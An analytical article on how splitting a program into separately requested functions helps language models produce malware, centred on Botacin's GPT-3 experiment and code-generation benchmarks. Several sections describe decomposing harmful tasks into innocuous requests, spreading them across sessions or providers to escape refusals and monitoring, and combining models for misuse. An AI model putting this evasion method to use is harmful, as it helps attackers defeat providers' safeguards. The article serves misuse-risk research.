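# Building malware from separately requested functions: why splitting a task helps language models write harmful code, and what this means for misuse risk

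## What does it mean to build a program from separately requested functions?

A large language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a written input, called a prompt. That text can be computer code, and many people now write software by describing what they want to a model. They can ask for a whole program at once, or ask for the pieces separately and combine them themselves. The difference became a security question when the computer scientist Marcus Botacin found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had trouble writing entire malware samples from complete descriptions but could write the parts.

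Malware is harmful software. Most of the definitions in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define it by its purpose. A typical entry covers software intended to carry out an unauthorised process that will damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. Purpose and authorisation are facts about people, and often can't be determined from a single piece of code. For example, the instructions that open a file and read its contents are much the same in an accounting package and in malware. Code that has both legitimate and harmful uses is called dual-use code.

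A function is a named piece of a program that does one job. The rest of the program can call it whenever that job is needed. A function's interface is what it takes in and what it gives back. A specification describes what a program or function has to do. Assembly means joining functions into one working program and testing the result.

### One program, requested in two ways

Consider a program that reads weather-station data, removes faulty readings, computes monthly averages and writes a report. Someone could ask a model for it like this:

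> Write a program that reads a file of daily temperatures from a weather station, removes faulty readings, computes the average temperature for each month and writes the results to a text report.

A full-specification prompt is a single request that describes the whole program and asks for all of it. It is short and leaves many decisions to the model. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark in which models build complete software projects from a written description, lists these decisions: how to organise the code, how to divide it into modules and how the components should interact. A request for one function leaves the model few of them.

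The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes daily station records in a format described in its *README File for Daily Global Historical Climatology Network (GHCN-Daily) Version 3.34*. Each line of a file holds one month of one kind of measurement, with room for 31 daily values. Temperatures are whole numbers in tenths of a degree Celsius, so 150 means 15.0 °C. A missing day appears as −9999, as does the 31st value in a 30-day month such as April. Every value has a quality flag, which is blank if the value passed all the checks and otherwise holds a letter for the check it failed. The files list daily maximum and minimum temperatures separately, and where they also give a daily average, the way it was calculated varies with the source. So "the average temperature for each month" could mean several things, and a model that receives only the prompt above has to guess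 which one is meant.

The alternative is task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller requests and combining the results later. The weather program divides naturally into four functions:

| Function | Takes in | Gives back |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The name of a station file | A list of daily maximum temperatures, each with year, month, day, value in °C and quality flag |
| Clean | The list from Read | The same list without missing days and without values that failed a quality check |
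| Average | The list from Clean | For each month, the average and the number of days behind it, or "no value" if too many days are missing |
| Report | The monthly averages and a name for the report | A text file with one line per month |

A building block is a function that does one part of a larger program's work and that a model generates in response to a separate request. Someone requesting Average might ask for a function that takes a list of dated temperatures and returns the mean for each calendar month, without mentioning weather stations. A pharmacist who keeps a temperature log for a vaccine refrigerator could send the same request.

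Even here, one part constrains another. A monthly average means little if half the month is missing, so the person has to decide how many missing days to allow. *GSOM documentation* describes monthly summaries of these station records, in which the average dew point counts as missing if more than five days in the month, or more than three in a row, are missing or flagged. To apply this rule to temperatures, the person has to include it in the request for Average. Clean then has to return the dates along with the values, because Average needs them to detect four missing days in a row.

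### Putting the parts together

To assemble the program, the person adds a short main section that calls Read, Clean, Average and Report in that order and passes each result to the next function. Programmers worked this way long before language models. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) describes a similar program that takes lines of text, makes every rotated version of each line, sorts them alphabetically and prints the list. In the conventional design, four modules handle input, rotation, sorting and output, and a fifth, "Master Control", does little more than run them in sequence. Once the programmers have specified all the interfaces, separate groups can write the modules with little communication. A tester can then check each module alone and trace a fault to the one responsible. The procedure is nearly the same when a language model writes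 the modules instead of separate groups.

Errors usually arise where the functions connect. Suppose that every day in April reached 15.0 °C. Read divides every number by ten to convert it to degrees, which turns the missing-day marker −9999 into −999.9. Clean, which was requested to remove every −9999, therefore removes nothing. Average then adds thirty values of 15.0 and one of −999.9, divides by 31 and gives an April average of −17.7 °C. Each function has done what its description specified, and the program has run without an error message.

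A test on January alone would miss the fault, because a complete January has 31 days and no empty place, so its average would be correct. February, with three empty places in an ordinary year, would get an obviously wrong average of −83.2 °C if its days were equally warm. Other mismatches are harder to spot. If both Read and Average divide by ten, the April figure becomes 1.5 °C, which is believable for a colder place.

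An end-to-end test, which checks whether the whole task succeeds and not only its steps, would expose these errors. For the weather program, the tester could make up a small file with a short month, a missing day and a flagged value, work out the correct averages by hand, and compare them with the program's output. If they differ, the tester can check what each function passed to the next to find where the error began.

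### The person's share of the work

In this example the model writes nearly all the code, but the person chooses the parts, defines the interfaces, puts the calls in order and recognises that −17.7 °C is wrong. These jobs take few lines of code but require a fair amount of knowledge about programming and weather data.

How a program is divided affects how easy it is to change. Parnas compared two divisions of his text program, both of which work. The conventional one makes each processing step a module, and a change in how the program stores its lines forces a change in every module. His alternative hides the storage method inside one module, so only that module has to change. The four weather functions also follow the processing steps and share some of this weakness, because a new layout for the daily list would affect Read, Clean and Average.

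How much of this work a person must do varies. When *Parsel* (2022), a system for composing programs from described functions, failed to implement a function, it could prompt a language model to propose smaller functions underneath it, and repeat the process on those. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do both the planning and the coding. One copy of a model writes a plan consisting of function names, inputs, outputs and short descriptions. Another copy writes several versions of each function from the plan. A computer then tries combinations of the versions against a set of tests. With *k* versions of each of *n* functions there are *k*ⁿ possible programs, so eight versions of each of the four weather functions would mean 32 pieces of generated code and 4,096 candidate programs.

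That search needs tests that automatically mark an answer right or wrong, as competitive programming problems have. A weather report has no such tests until somebody supplies them. Models can write tests, and *RepoZero* (2026), another benchmark for building whole projects from scratch, identifies self-verification as an important technique. But code will pass a test that rests on the same mistaken assumption. If the model wrongly writes the code for a file of whole degrees, its test file will probably hold whole degrees too.

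### One conversation, separate sessions, different models

The person can request all four functions in one conversation, in separate sessions, or from different models. This choice affects how much each request can draw on the others, though the finished program may look the same in each case.

Within one conversation, the model's input includes the functions written earlier. When the person requests Average, that input contains the code for Read, which already converts to degrees, so the model is less likely to divide by ten a second time. In a separate session, the input contains only what the person includes in the new request, unless the product carries information over from earlier sessions.

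Decugis and colleagues give this difference a mathematical form. Write *D* for the plan and *I*₁, …, *I*ₙ for the functions. When a model writes the whole program in one go, the probability of each function depends on the plan and on all the functions before it:

*p*(*I*ᵢ | *D*, *I*₁, …, *I*ᵢ₋₁)

When the model writes the functions separately, only the plan remains:

*p*(*I*ᵢ | *D*)

*D* must then contain every detail of the other functions that each function depends on. This reduces precision, so Decugis and colleagues expect no advantage from separate generation on a single attempt, and their results fit that expectation. With only 5,000 tokens (the units of text that a model generates) per problem, their method solved 18% of a set of programming problems, against 29% for a standard training method that writes whole programs. With 500,000 tokens, and so many combinations to try, it solved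 48% against 44%. Splitting a task therefore does not automatically make it easier for a model, and much depends on the plan and on how many attempts the person can make.

Using different models separates the parts further, since they may share only their interfaces. Each part can also go to a model that can write it and won't refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that combinations of a stronger and a weaker model succeeded at harmful tasks more often than either model alone.

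The arrangement also determines who can see all the requests. A provider's records keep requests from one conversation together, while those from separate sessions are scattered. If the requests go to models from several companies, no single provider has them all. Some of the work may not appear in any provider's records, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without the developer's supervision.

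### Splitting a task is different from overcoming a refusal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI with guidance from over 100 experts, describes several safeguards that providers use to limit misuse. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. They also filter prompts and outputs, and monitor use of the service so that they can cut off malicious users.

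Jailbreaking is wording a prompt so that a model gives an answer it is supposed to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term broadly, as submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards, and includes splitting a harmful task into innocuous parts. This fits the intent of a person who splits a task to avoid a refusal. However, a reworded harmful request is still one the model should turn down, whereas the requests in a split task may all be ones it ought to answer, like the one for monthly averages. Most people who split a programming task have no refusal to avoid and do it because programmers have worked that way for decades.

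A model might supply the parts of a program but not the whole for two reasons. On the competence explanation, the model can write each function but can't write the whole program correctly. On the safeguard explanation, it could write the whole program but would refuse, and it accepts requests for the parts because each one looks harmless. Both can hold for the same model and task, but they have different consequences for risk. If competence is the obstacle, the person who splits the task supplies the skill the model lacks, so the danger comes mainly from people who can already program. Better models then reduce the need for splitting and let people with less skill obtain the whole program. If refusals are the obstacle, better models do not remove the reason to split, and may write the parts more reliably. Changing how providers judge requests would help in that case.

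A harmless program helps to distinguish the explanations, because a model has no reason to refuse it. If a model fails at the complete weather program but succeeds at the four functions, the cause must be limited competence or the wording of the requests. Models still fail at complete harmless programs, at least much larger ones. *RepoZero* reports a success rate of about 40% for leading models on its tasks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks for entire software projects in 11 programming languages, and 13 models solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of its 186 tasks at the first attempt. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between their figures does not measure progress. The range within *E2E-SWE* shows how much the competence explanation depends on the model used.

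## What did the original experiment with GPT-3 find?

In *GPThreats-3* (2023), Botacin asked whether attackers could already use large language models to generate malware and, if so, how. He used GPT-3 to represent these models. Security researchers had worried about this for some time, but he knew of only one earlier paper that dealt with malware generation, a 2021 evaluation of OpenAI's Codex by Chen, Tworek and colleagues. They concluded that such models did little to make malware easier to create.

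Botacin considered less skilled attackers and left out advanced ones, who might train their own models. His main hypothesis was that less skilled attackers would gain the most, because the model would reduce what they had to learn. His second hypothesis was that, if the model made too many mistakes for beginners, skilled attackers could build it into a kit for others, who would pick descriptions from a menu and receive newly written code.

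### The model and the test of success

The experiment used the default GPT-3 model, davinci, with its standard settings. Botacin sent it more than 20,000 automated queries, asking for C programs for Windows, the operating system that malware most often targets. GPT-3 can answer the same request differently each time, so he repeated his requests and looked for a useful answer among the results.

To count as working, a sample had to compile, meaning that a standard tool could translate the code into a program the computer can run. It also had to behave as expected in a sandbox, an isolated environment where researchers run suspicious programs and record what they do. Botacin judged this by comparing the recorded activity with what he expected from the source code. This is a reasonable end-to-end test of whether a program does what its code describes, but it does not show that the program would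 achieve anything against a real target with security software running.

Before asking GPT-3 for any malware, Botacin tested how well it knew the ready-made functions that malware relies on. He examined about 21,000 real malware samples, which a security company had collected from infected machines over eight years, and found 11,775 different functions from 250 libraries. GPT-3 supported about 2,700 of these functions, or 23%. He counted a function as supported if the model named the right library and produced code containing the function at the first attempt, even if the code did not work. The model supported around half of the functions in the libraries that malware uses most. Botacin judged that this might be enough for many common tasks, and he chose the tasks for the main experiment accordingly.

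### Asking for everything at once

Botacin started with the simplest approach an attacker might try, writing 31 short requests that each named a type of malware or a known technique. He repeated each request ten times. GPT-3 tended to answer the most general request with text about malware instead of code. When he forced it to write code by specifying a programming language, the best answers were fragments that only carried out one action common in malware.

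When asked for well-known attacks, the model wrote working code for some older ones but failed on more recent ones. Botacin thinks this was probably because public repositories held fewer examples of the recent attacks. The model also wrote correct code when given one common name for a technique, but code for a different technique when given the other. It seems to have been recalling published examples more than working out how a program should function.

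None of these requests was a full-specification prompt, because naming a type of malware leaves almost every decision to the model. A later test came closer. Botacin described several parts in one request and asked GPT-3 for a single program containing all of them. GPT-3 could combine at most five parts. It handled very long descriptions poorly, especially when he specified how one part should work internally, because it then applied that instruction to the whole program.

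He gives no success rate for the joined programs and no number of attempts. His best-known finding is therefore unevenly supported. He measured how often GPT-3 could write the parts, but his claim that it had trouble with complete descriptions rests mostly on his account of what happened when he tried.

### Ten building blocks

To choose the parts, Botacin looked for groups of functions that often occur together in real malware and that GPT-3 supported. He matched these groups to a published classification of malicious behaviour and took the ten most common behaviours, two of which he had identified by hand. He therefore knew in advance that GPT-3 could handle most of the functions the parts needed. This is a sensible way to test whether the method can work, but the success rates may not apply to parts chosen for other reasons.

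Each request described one function and its interface. It also included some fixed constraints, because without them the model tended to produce code that did not fit the intended program. A script then tried to generate each block 100 times. The averages below are calculated from Botacin's figures for the separate blocks.

| Measure | Lowest block | Highest block | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
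| Length of the first working version | 5 lines | 37 lines | 13 lines |
| Share that compiled | 60% | 99% | 81% |
| Share that worked | 10% | 90% | 36% |
| First attempt that worked | 2nd | 5th | 2.7 |
| Time per attempt | 2.1 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

The ten blocks of code total only 134 lines, but the model usually got them wrong. The method was still practical because another attempt took about three seconds and every block worked by the fifth attempt.

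How often a block compiled was a poor guide to how often it worked. The block that compiled most often did so in 99% of attempts but worked in only 20%. Length was also a poor guide. Of the two five-line blocks, one worked in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%, while the longest block worked in 30%. Botacin concludes that GPT-3 generates less complex blocks more easily, but his figures support this only weakly.

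The rates may also be less exact than they look. All ten working rates are multiples of ten, while most of the compilation rates are not. A hundred attempts per block would hardly ever produce ten round numbers, so Botacin probably ran only about ten versions of each block in the sandbox, although he does not say so. In that case, a measured rate of 10% would mean one success in ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

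### What the 67 seconds leave out

The script produced its first complete working sample, with all ten blocks, after 67 seconds. This figure is plausible, because the blocks needed 27 attempts in total, which would take about 73 seconds at the average times listed. It also doesn't depend on an unusually lucky run. At the listed working rates, and if attempts were independent, an average run would need about 44 attempts and take roughly two minutes.

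However, the measured time covers only the script's run. Before the script started, Botacin had chosen the ten parts, defined their interfaces and written the core of the program, which called the functions in the right order. He had also studied the errors that GPT-3 made repeatedly and automated the fixes. The script only had to fill the empty functions with the model's answers and test the result.

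Botacin does not report how long the preparation took. It required someone who knew what the finished program should do and could tell why a version had failed. Botacin is a specialist whose research covers malware detectors and sandboxes. He acknowledges that attackers would have to plan the components before asking the model to write them, and that an attacker who had to repair every block by hand would lose much of the benefit of automatic generation.

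His main hypothesis was about less skilled attackers, but no novices took part. The experiment had neither a group that attempted the task with the model nor a comparison group that attempted it without. He also did not measure how long the same work would take an experienced programmer, or someone adapting malware already available online. We therefore can't determine the model's uplift from this experiment, which is how much more a given person achieves with the model than with the means they already had.

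The results fit his second hypothesis better than his first. A skilled person built a system that could then run by itself, and such a system could in principle be given to someone less skilled. The experiment did not test whether that person could use it. Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues (2023) add in *An Attacker's Dream?* that writing code is only one part of an attack, and that the other parts, such as running the necessary infrastructure, may keep some people out.

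### How many variants worked?

Botacin next used the same system to produce variants, which are programs that do the same thing with different code. He generated ten versions of each of the ten blocks and combined them. He puts the number of combinations at 10,000 and reports that 4,820 of them worked.

The first number, 10,000, can't be right as described, because ten versions of each of ten blocks allow ten billion (10¹⁰) combinations. Ten versions of each of four blocks would allow 10,000.

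The second number does not follow from the success rates of the blocks. If ten versions of each block worked at the listed rates, there would be between one and nine working versions of each, and the number of combinations made entirely of working versions would be

7 × 1 × 9 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 36,288

That is about one in 276,000 combinations, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain no working programs. For 48% of them to work, each block would have to work about 93% of the time. If he varied only the four most reliable blocks and the other six worked every time, 7 × 9 × 4 × 4 = 1,008 of the 10,000 combinations would work, which is about 10%, still far below 48%.

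Botacin could still have reached a total of 4,820 if he used only versions that had already passed the test, since he had more than enough of them to build that many programs. But then the total would mainly reflect how many he decided to build, and the success rate of just under 50% would not measure the model's ability. He refers readers to an appendix for details of the variants, but it only examines how similar they are to each other. The total also doesn't match his timetable of creating and submitting one sample every five minutes for 14 days, which makes 4,032 samples; 4,820 would take almost 17 days.

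It seems reasonable to accept that the method can produce thousands of variants, and to treat the exact count and the 48% as unexplained. The variants were also less diverse than one might expect from their number. They all shared the core Botacin had written, and when he grouped files by similarity at a 90% threshold, all of them fell into one family.

Botacin submitted the working variants to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Between 4 and 55 products detected each sample. In the first days, the products detected about 20% of the samples on average, and after the first week about 50%. The later samples were new files, so the products were not just detecting files they had encountered before. He suggests that they had begun to detect the structure the variants shared, which is plausible, though he did not test it separately. If so, changing the code inside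 the blocks gave an attacker an advantage for days rather than indefinitely.

Botacin also tested whether GPT-3 could help defenders, using a real malware sample whose author had made the code hard to read. The model could make the code more readable when he asked for one change at a time. It could not run the code to see what it did, so an analyst would still need other tools.

### Did GPT-3 refuse anything?

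Botacin reports no refusals. The failures he describes are text where he wanted code, and code that did too little, did not compile or did not behave as intended. He did not count refusals as a separate category, so his results do not establish that there were none. But some of his requests asked for malware by name, and frequent refusals would have been noticeable across more than 20,000 queries.

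Botacin was aware that other products did have safeguards. The slides for his workshop talk include one on ChatGPT titled "Prompt Protection". Separate slides cover the problems with text and code in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. He summarizes the result for whole programs as "One cannot write malware at once."

In May 2023, Pa Pa and colleagues at Yokohama National University and Delft University of Technology found more direct evidence. They used OpenAI models to produce working malware and attack tools of up to about 400 lines within 90 minutes, including debugging. ChatGPT refused to write three of the nine programs in their experiments. The model text-davinci-003, which they used through the Playground, refused none, and they suspected that OpenAI had not switched on the safety controls there.

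The comparison is imperfect because Botacin identifies his model only as davinci, and it may have been an earlier version. But among the models with reported refusal data, one of the closest to his refused no requests. His result is best read as support for the competence explanation, although GPT-3 succeeded only some of the time even when asked for the separate parts.

### How soon did the result date?

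Pa Pa and colleagues prepared requests that each listed everything the program had to do, which made them much closer to full-specification prompts than Botacin's short ones. Text-davinci-003 returned code for all nine. Nearly all the code from the systems they tested needed debugging, which took an average of 25 minutes for this model. It would probably have taken longer if the same developers had not already debugged the same programs from two other systems. Still, in the year Botacin published, a related model was getting much further with whole programs than Botacin had found.

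The amount of detail in the request still mattered. Pa Pa and colleagues also tested Auto-GPT, an open-source program that divides a goal into smaller tasks and writes its own prompts to an OpenAI model. It produced none of the nine programs when they gave it only a general goal, but it produced code for all nine when they listed the functions each program should have. Auto-GPT could split the task itself, but a person still had to know which functions to ask for. This agrees with Botacin's experiment, in which generic requests produced fragments.

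In *GPThreats* (2024), a conference talk, Botacin presented results for the same ten blocks with Copilot, a newer coding assistant. Copilot did better than GPT-3 on seven blocks and worse on three, including one where the working rate fell from 30% to 4%. Its working rates ranged from 4% to 100% and averaged 49%, compared with 36% for GPT-3. The comparison needs some caution because Copilot's working rate is higher than its compilation rate for four blocks, which is impossible if both are shares of the same attempts.

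### How a later survey restated the finding

GPT-3 wrote each building block correctly often enough that a script could keep trying until it succeeded. Blocks worked in 36% of attempts on average, and never on the first attempt. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025) accurately reports that GPT-3 struggles to create entire malware from one prompt, but its claim that the model "excels" at producing individual malicious functions is hard to reconcile with these results. Botacin encouraged that reading by stating in his abstract that GPT-3 can "easily" construct malware from descriptions of building blocks.

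The survey also changes other details. It reports Botacin's range of 4 to 55 detecting products as "4 out of 55", as if 55 products had scanned the file. In another of his tests on the same service, the total was 70. Jelodar and colleagues also describe the 4,820 variants as rewrites of existing malware, but Botacin assembled them from newly generated blocks. They present the method as lowering the skill that criminals need, which Botacin hypothesized but did not measure.

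The context in which Jelodar and colleagues cite Botacin may mislead readers more than any of these details. Botacin's experiment contains no evidence that GPT-3 refused to write the whole program, or that splitting the task got around a refusal. A reader could easily conclude both, because Jelodar and colleagues cite the study where they say that models do not write malicious code when asked directly, and then immediately discuss the restrictions that prevent it.

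## Why can a model write the parts when it cannot write the whole?

GPT-3 wrote Botacin's building blocks correctly in about a third of attempts. That was enough, because his script could test each block and request it again if it failed. But a program made of ten such blocks works only if all ten are right, so a model that often gets one block wrong will nearly always get something wrong in the whole program. This is the main part of the competence explanation. Models also write functions that don't fit together, apply instructions in the wrong place, and have seen few examples of some combinations of tasks. These problems affect harmless programs as much as malware.

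### How errors multiply

Suppose someone extends the weather program from four functions to ten. The six new functions find a station, convert units, count missing days, pick out record temperatures, compare each month with a long-term average and draw a chart. Suppose also that a model writes each function correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others.

Suppose a program needs ten functions, and a model has probability *p* of writing each one correctly, independently of the others. If the model writes the whole program in one attempt, the probability that all ten functions are right is *p*¹⁰. A person who discards every failed program and asks again will need 1/*p*¹⁰ attempts on average. If the person requests the functions separately and can tell whether each one works, only the failed functions have to be requested again. Each function then takes 1/*p* requests on average,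 so all ten take 10/*p*. For a program with *n* functions, the averages are 1/*p*ⁿ attempts at the whole program and *n*/*p* requests for separate functions.

| Chance that a function works | Chance that all ten work in one attempt | Average attempts at the whole program | Average requests for separate functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 9,537 | 25 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 165 | 17 |
| 80% | 11% | 9.3 | 12.5 |
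| 90% | 35% | 2.9 | 11 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 10 |

The difference is very large in the first row, which is close to Botacin's average, and almost disappears in the last. Above a success rate of about 77% per function, asking for the whole program takes fewer requests than asking for the parts, but the model still generates more code because every attempt at the whole contains ten functions.

These figures exaggerate the problem with whole programs in one respect, because few people would throw away a program when nine of its ten functions work. Most would keep the nine and ask for the tenth again, which is already a form of task decomposition.

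### Errors are not independent

*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking the assumption that each function succeeds or fails separately. It tested five models from 2025 on 300 Python tasks. In each task the model had to write a class, which is a group of functions, called methods, that share data. The classes averaged about 118 lines and nine methods, so they were similar in size to Botacin's program.

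The best model wrote 84% of the methods correctly but only 46% of the classes. The formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts that about 20% of the classes would be correct. The errors must have clustered, with several in some classes and none in others. The formula therefore gives too low a success rate for whole programs, at least for this model.

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much repeating them helps. Chen and colleagues had each model try every class five times. If each attempt by the best model had an independent 46% chance of success, at least one of the five would have succeeded for 95% of the classes. The actual figure was 56%, because the model mostly failed at the same classes each time. A setting that kept its answers similar across attempts probably contributed. Single methods showed the same pattern, and about 11% of them were wrong in all five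 attempts.

This matters for the *n*/*p* estimate, which assumes that the model will eventually get every function right. Ten functions that each work 40% of the time take 25 requests on average, but if one of them works only 1% of the time, the average rises to more than 120. If the model never gets that function right, the person has to write it, divide it further or use another model. The hardest function therefore largely determines how long the job takes, which an average success rate can hide.

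The estimate also counts requests but not the work of testing. The monthly averages are easy to check, but to test the function that draws a chart, somebody has to look at the chart and know what it should look like. If a test misses a fault, the fault goes into the assembled program, where errors multiply as before.

### Functions that do not fit together

A function can be correct by itself and still break the program, as when two weather functions both divided by ten. When a model writes many functions, the names, inputs or outputs in one place tend to stop matching those used in the rest of the code.

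Chen and colleagues give several examples. One class stored a session identifier under a name that began with an underscore, but a method later looked for it without the underscore. In another, the model added a required input to a method, which broke the existing code that called it. In a third, a method reported an unknown value with a different type of error from the one specified. In each case, a reviewer who saw only the faulty method might have approved it.

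The researchers examined 500 classes that had failed even though some of their methods worked. They attributed 56% of the failures to logic errors and 38% to dependency errors, in which the code did not correctly use the methods, data or libraries it relied on. Invalid code accounted for only 0.6%. The sample included only partly successful classes from the best model for each way of generating them, so the shares may differ for failures in general.

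Drift lowers the odds further. If all ten weather functions pass their own tests, but each of the nine connections between them has a 95% chance of being right, the assembled program works only 63% of the time. A person can improve these odds by defining the interfaces before asking for any code, as Botacin did.

### What happens when researchers compare the two methods?

Classes are a useful size for this comparison. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that tests on entire software projects can't show whether a model failed because it was unable to write a class or because it lost track of the rest of the project.

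Chen and colleagues compared five ways of generating the same classes. The table below shows how often a single attempt produced a fully correct class. In the last column, the model wrote the methods one at a time and could see the ones it had already written. Chen and colleagues tried three orders for writing the methods, and the table shows the result from each model's best order, which slightly overstates how well this approach works.

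| Model | Whole class at once | Methods written in isolation, then joined | Methods in sequence, best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9% | 17.7% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 1.3% | 48.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.1% | 21.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5% | 7.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6% | 13.5% | 46.3% |

Every model did worse when it wrote the methods in isolation. Only 8% of Gemini's methods worked in this condition, compared with 81% when it wrote whole classes. No other model fell nearly as far, so something else may have gone wrong with Gemini. The pattern holds without Gemini, though, and Decugis and colleagues also expected separate generation to bring no advantage on a single attempt.

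Splitting the program made it possible in Botacin's experiment, but Botacin also replaced the blocks that failed. Chen and colleagues joined the methods after one attempt at each, without testing them first. Splitting a program seems to help mainly because it lets a person replace faulty parts, and splitting alone can make the result worse.

Unlike a typical full-specification prompt, the request for a whole class also included a skeleton that listed every method with its inputs, outputs and a description. Someone had therefore divided the task and defined the interfaces before the model began. The comparison shows how well models write code from an existing plan, but it provides little evidence about whether they can make the plan.

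### Did splitting help older models more?

*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the first study of this kind, tested 11 models on 100 handwritten Python classes. Nine of the models did better when they wrote each class method by method. CodeGeeX, for example, completed nine more classes when it wrote the methods in sequence, and SantaCoder completed seven more. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when they wrote the whole class at once.

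Du and colleagues suggest that the weaker models could not use long instructions well. They cite earlier research in which models used information at the beginning and end of an input better than information in the middle. GPT-3 had a similar difficulty when it applied an instruction about one part of Botacin's program to the whole program. A request for a single function avoids this problem because the instruction has no other part to apply to.

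The class descriptions in *ClassEval* averaged about 260 tokens, which is less than a page of text and was long only by the standards of 2023. Of all the causes, difficulty with long instructions has probably faded the most.

Faults in the benchmark also cast some doubt on the 2023 comparison. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, found incomplete descriptions and faulty tests in *ClassEval*, repaired them, and ran eight newer models on both versions. Writing the whole class beat writing the methods in sequence by an average of 9.8 percentage points on the original version and 4.9 points on the repaired one. Gemini 3 Flash got 25% of whole classes correct on the original version and 57% on the repaired one. The faults may have affected the 2023 rankings too, but nobody seems to have rerun the original 11 models.

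Even on the repaired version, all eight models did worse when they wrote methods in isolation than when they wrote the whole class. Two of them did slightly better when they wrote the methods in sequence. Chen and colleagues also found that isolated generation did worse for the five models they tested, so all 13 results agree.

### Short functions are more familiar

A model has probably seen thousands of functions that compute an average, but it may never have seen a program that combines the ten weather functions in this way. It can write the common function partly from memory, but it has to work out the new combination. Botacin suspected this kind of effect when GPT-3 wrote working code for older attacks but failed at recent ones.

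Evidence that models write parts more reliably than wholes is limited. Du and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 85% of the short, independent functions in an older benchmark, HumanEval, but only 63% of the methods in the classes they tested. They attribute the difference to the fact that most methods in a class depend on other code. Some of the difference could also come from GPT-4 having seen HumanEval problems in training, because they had been public since 2021. Du and colleagues wrote their own tasks by hand to avoid this.

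Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*. They gave very small models the same tasks in Python, which is common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. The results differed significantly between the two languages. This fits the explanation, although the languages also differ in ways unrelated to how often they appear in training data.

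### Why faults are easier to find in small parts

If each function has a 40% chance of working, a program of ten functions contains six faulty ones on average, and one fault can hide another. Testing each function alone keeps faults in other functions from hiding its own.

Liang and colleagues built a system around this idea. It works out which methods call which others, then has the model write them in that order. The model receives tests for each method, usually four, before writing it, and can make up to three repairs if the code fails. With this system, the eight models completed between 46% and 71% of the classes, 12 to 26 percentage points more than each achieved with the best approach that had no such tests.

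Repairs explain less of this improvement than one might expect. The model gpt-oss-120B rose from 45% to 71%, but only 15 of its 412 methods needed any repair. Most of its gain must have come from something else, most likely the tests in the prompt. A sample file with the correct output removes the room for interpretation that an instruction like "remove faulty readings" leaves. Liang and colleagues did not try giving the same tests to a model that writes the whole class at once, so their results cannot separate the benefit of splitting from the benefit of a better description.

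When a method did need repair, the better models usually fixed it, in fewer than two rounds on average. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), had to repair 98 methods and needed an average of 2.6 rounds for each. This is reasonable evidence that models can correct a fault once a test has traced it to a small piece of code.

This system did not solve the problem of making the parts work together. The larger models got more than 90% of individual methods right with it, but at most 71% of complete classes. The better models' completion rates were also about 8 to 16 percentage points lower for classes whose methods called one another. Someone also had to write the tests, and a person who can write four good tests for every function already knows quite precisely what the program should do.

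### Does the gap still exist?

Limited competence is no longer much of a reason to split a small program by hand when using a leading model. Models still write the parts of a larger program better than the whole, but software increasingly does the splitting.

As models improve, the gap between writing the parts and writing the whole moves to larger programs instead of disappearing. If a model writes 90% of functions correctly and the errors are independent, a program of about seven functions has an even chance of working. At 99% the number is about 70, and at 99.9% about 700. Programs larger than that are more likely to fail than to work, even though the model writes nearly every function correctly.

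METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a related measure based on time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that length.

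METR's figures are for agents, systems that let a model use tools and work through many steps towards a goal. An agent can write a function, run it, read the error message and try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's earlier paper on the measure, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Greater reliability raises *p*, and adapting to mistakes replaces *p*ⁿ with something closer to *n*/*p*. Even when the user sends a single full-specification prompt, the agent can divide the task and test the parts, which Botacin had to arrange himself.

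An agent with a time horizon of several hours still fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR's tasks also have results it can score, unlike many real tasks. Still, writing a harmless program the size of Botacin's is now a modest task for a leading agent.

### What the Bun port adds

A much larger example is the translation of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes doing this with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and used about 50 agent workflows, which are repeated cycles of writing, reviewing and correcting. At peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. Sumner was the only supervising engineer, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed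 about a year.

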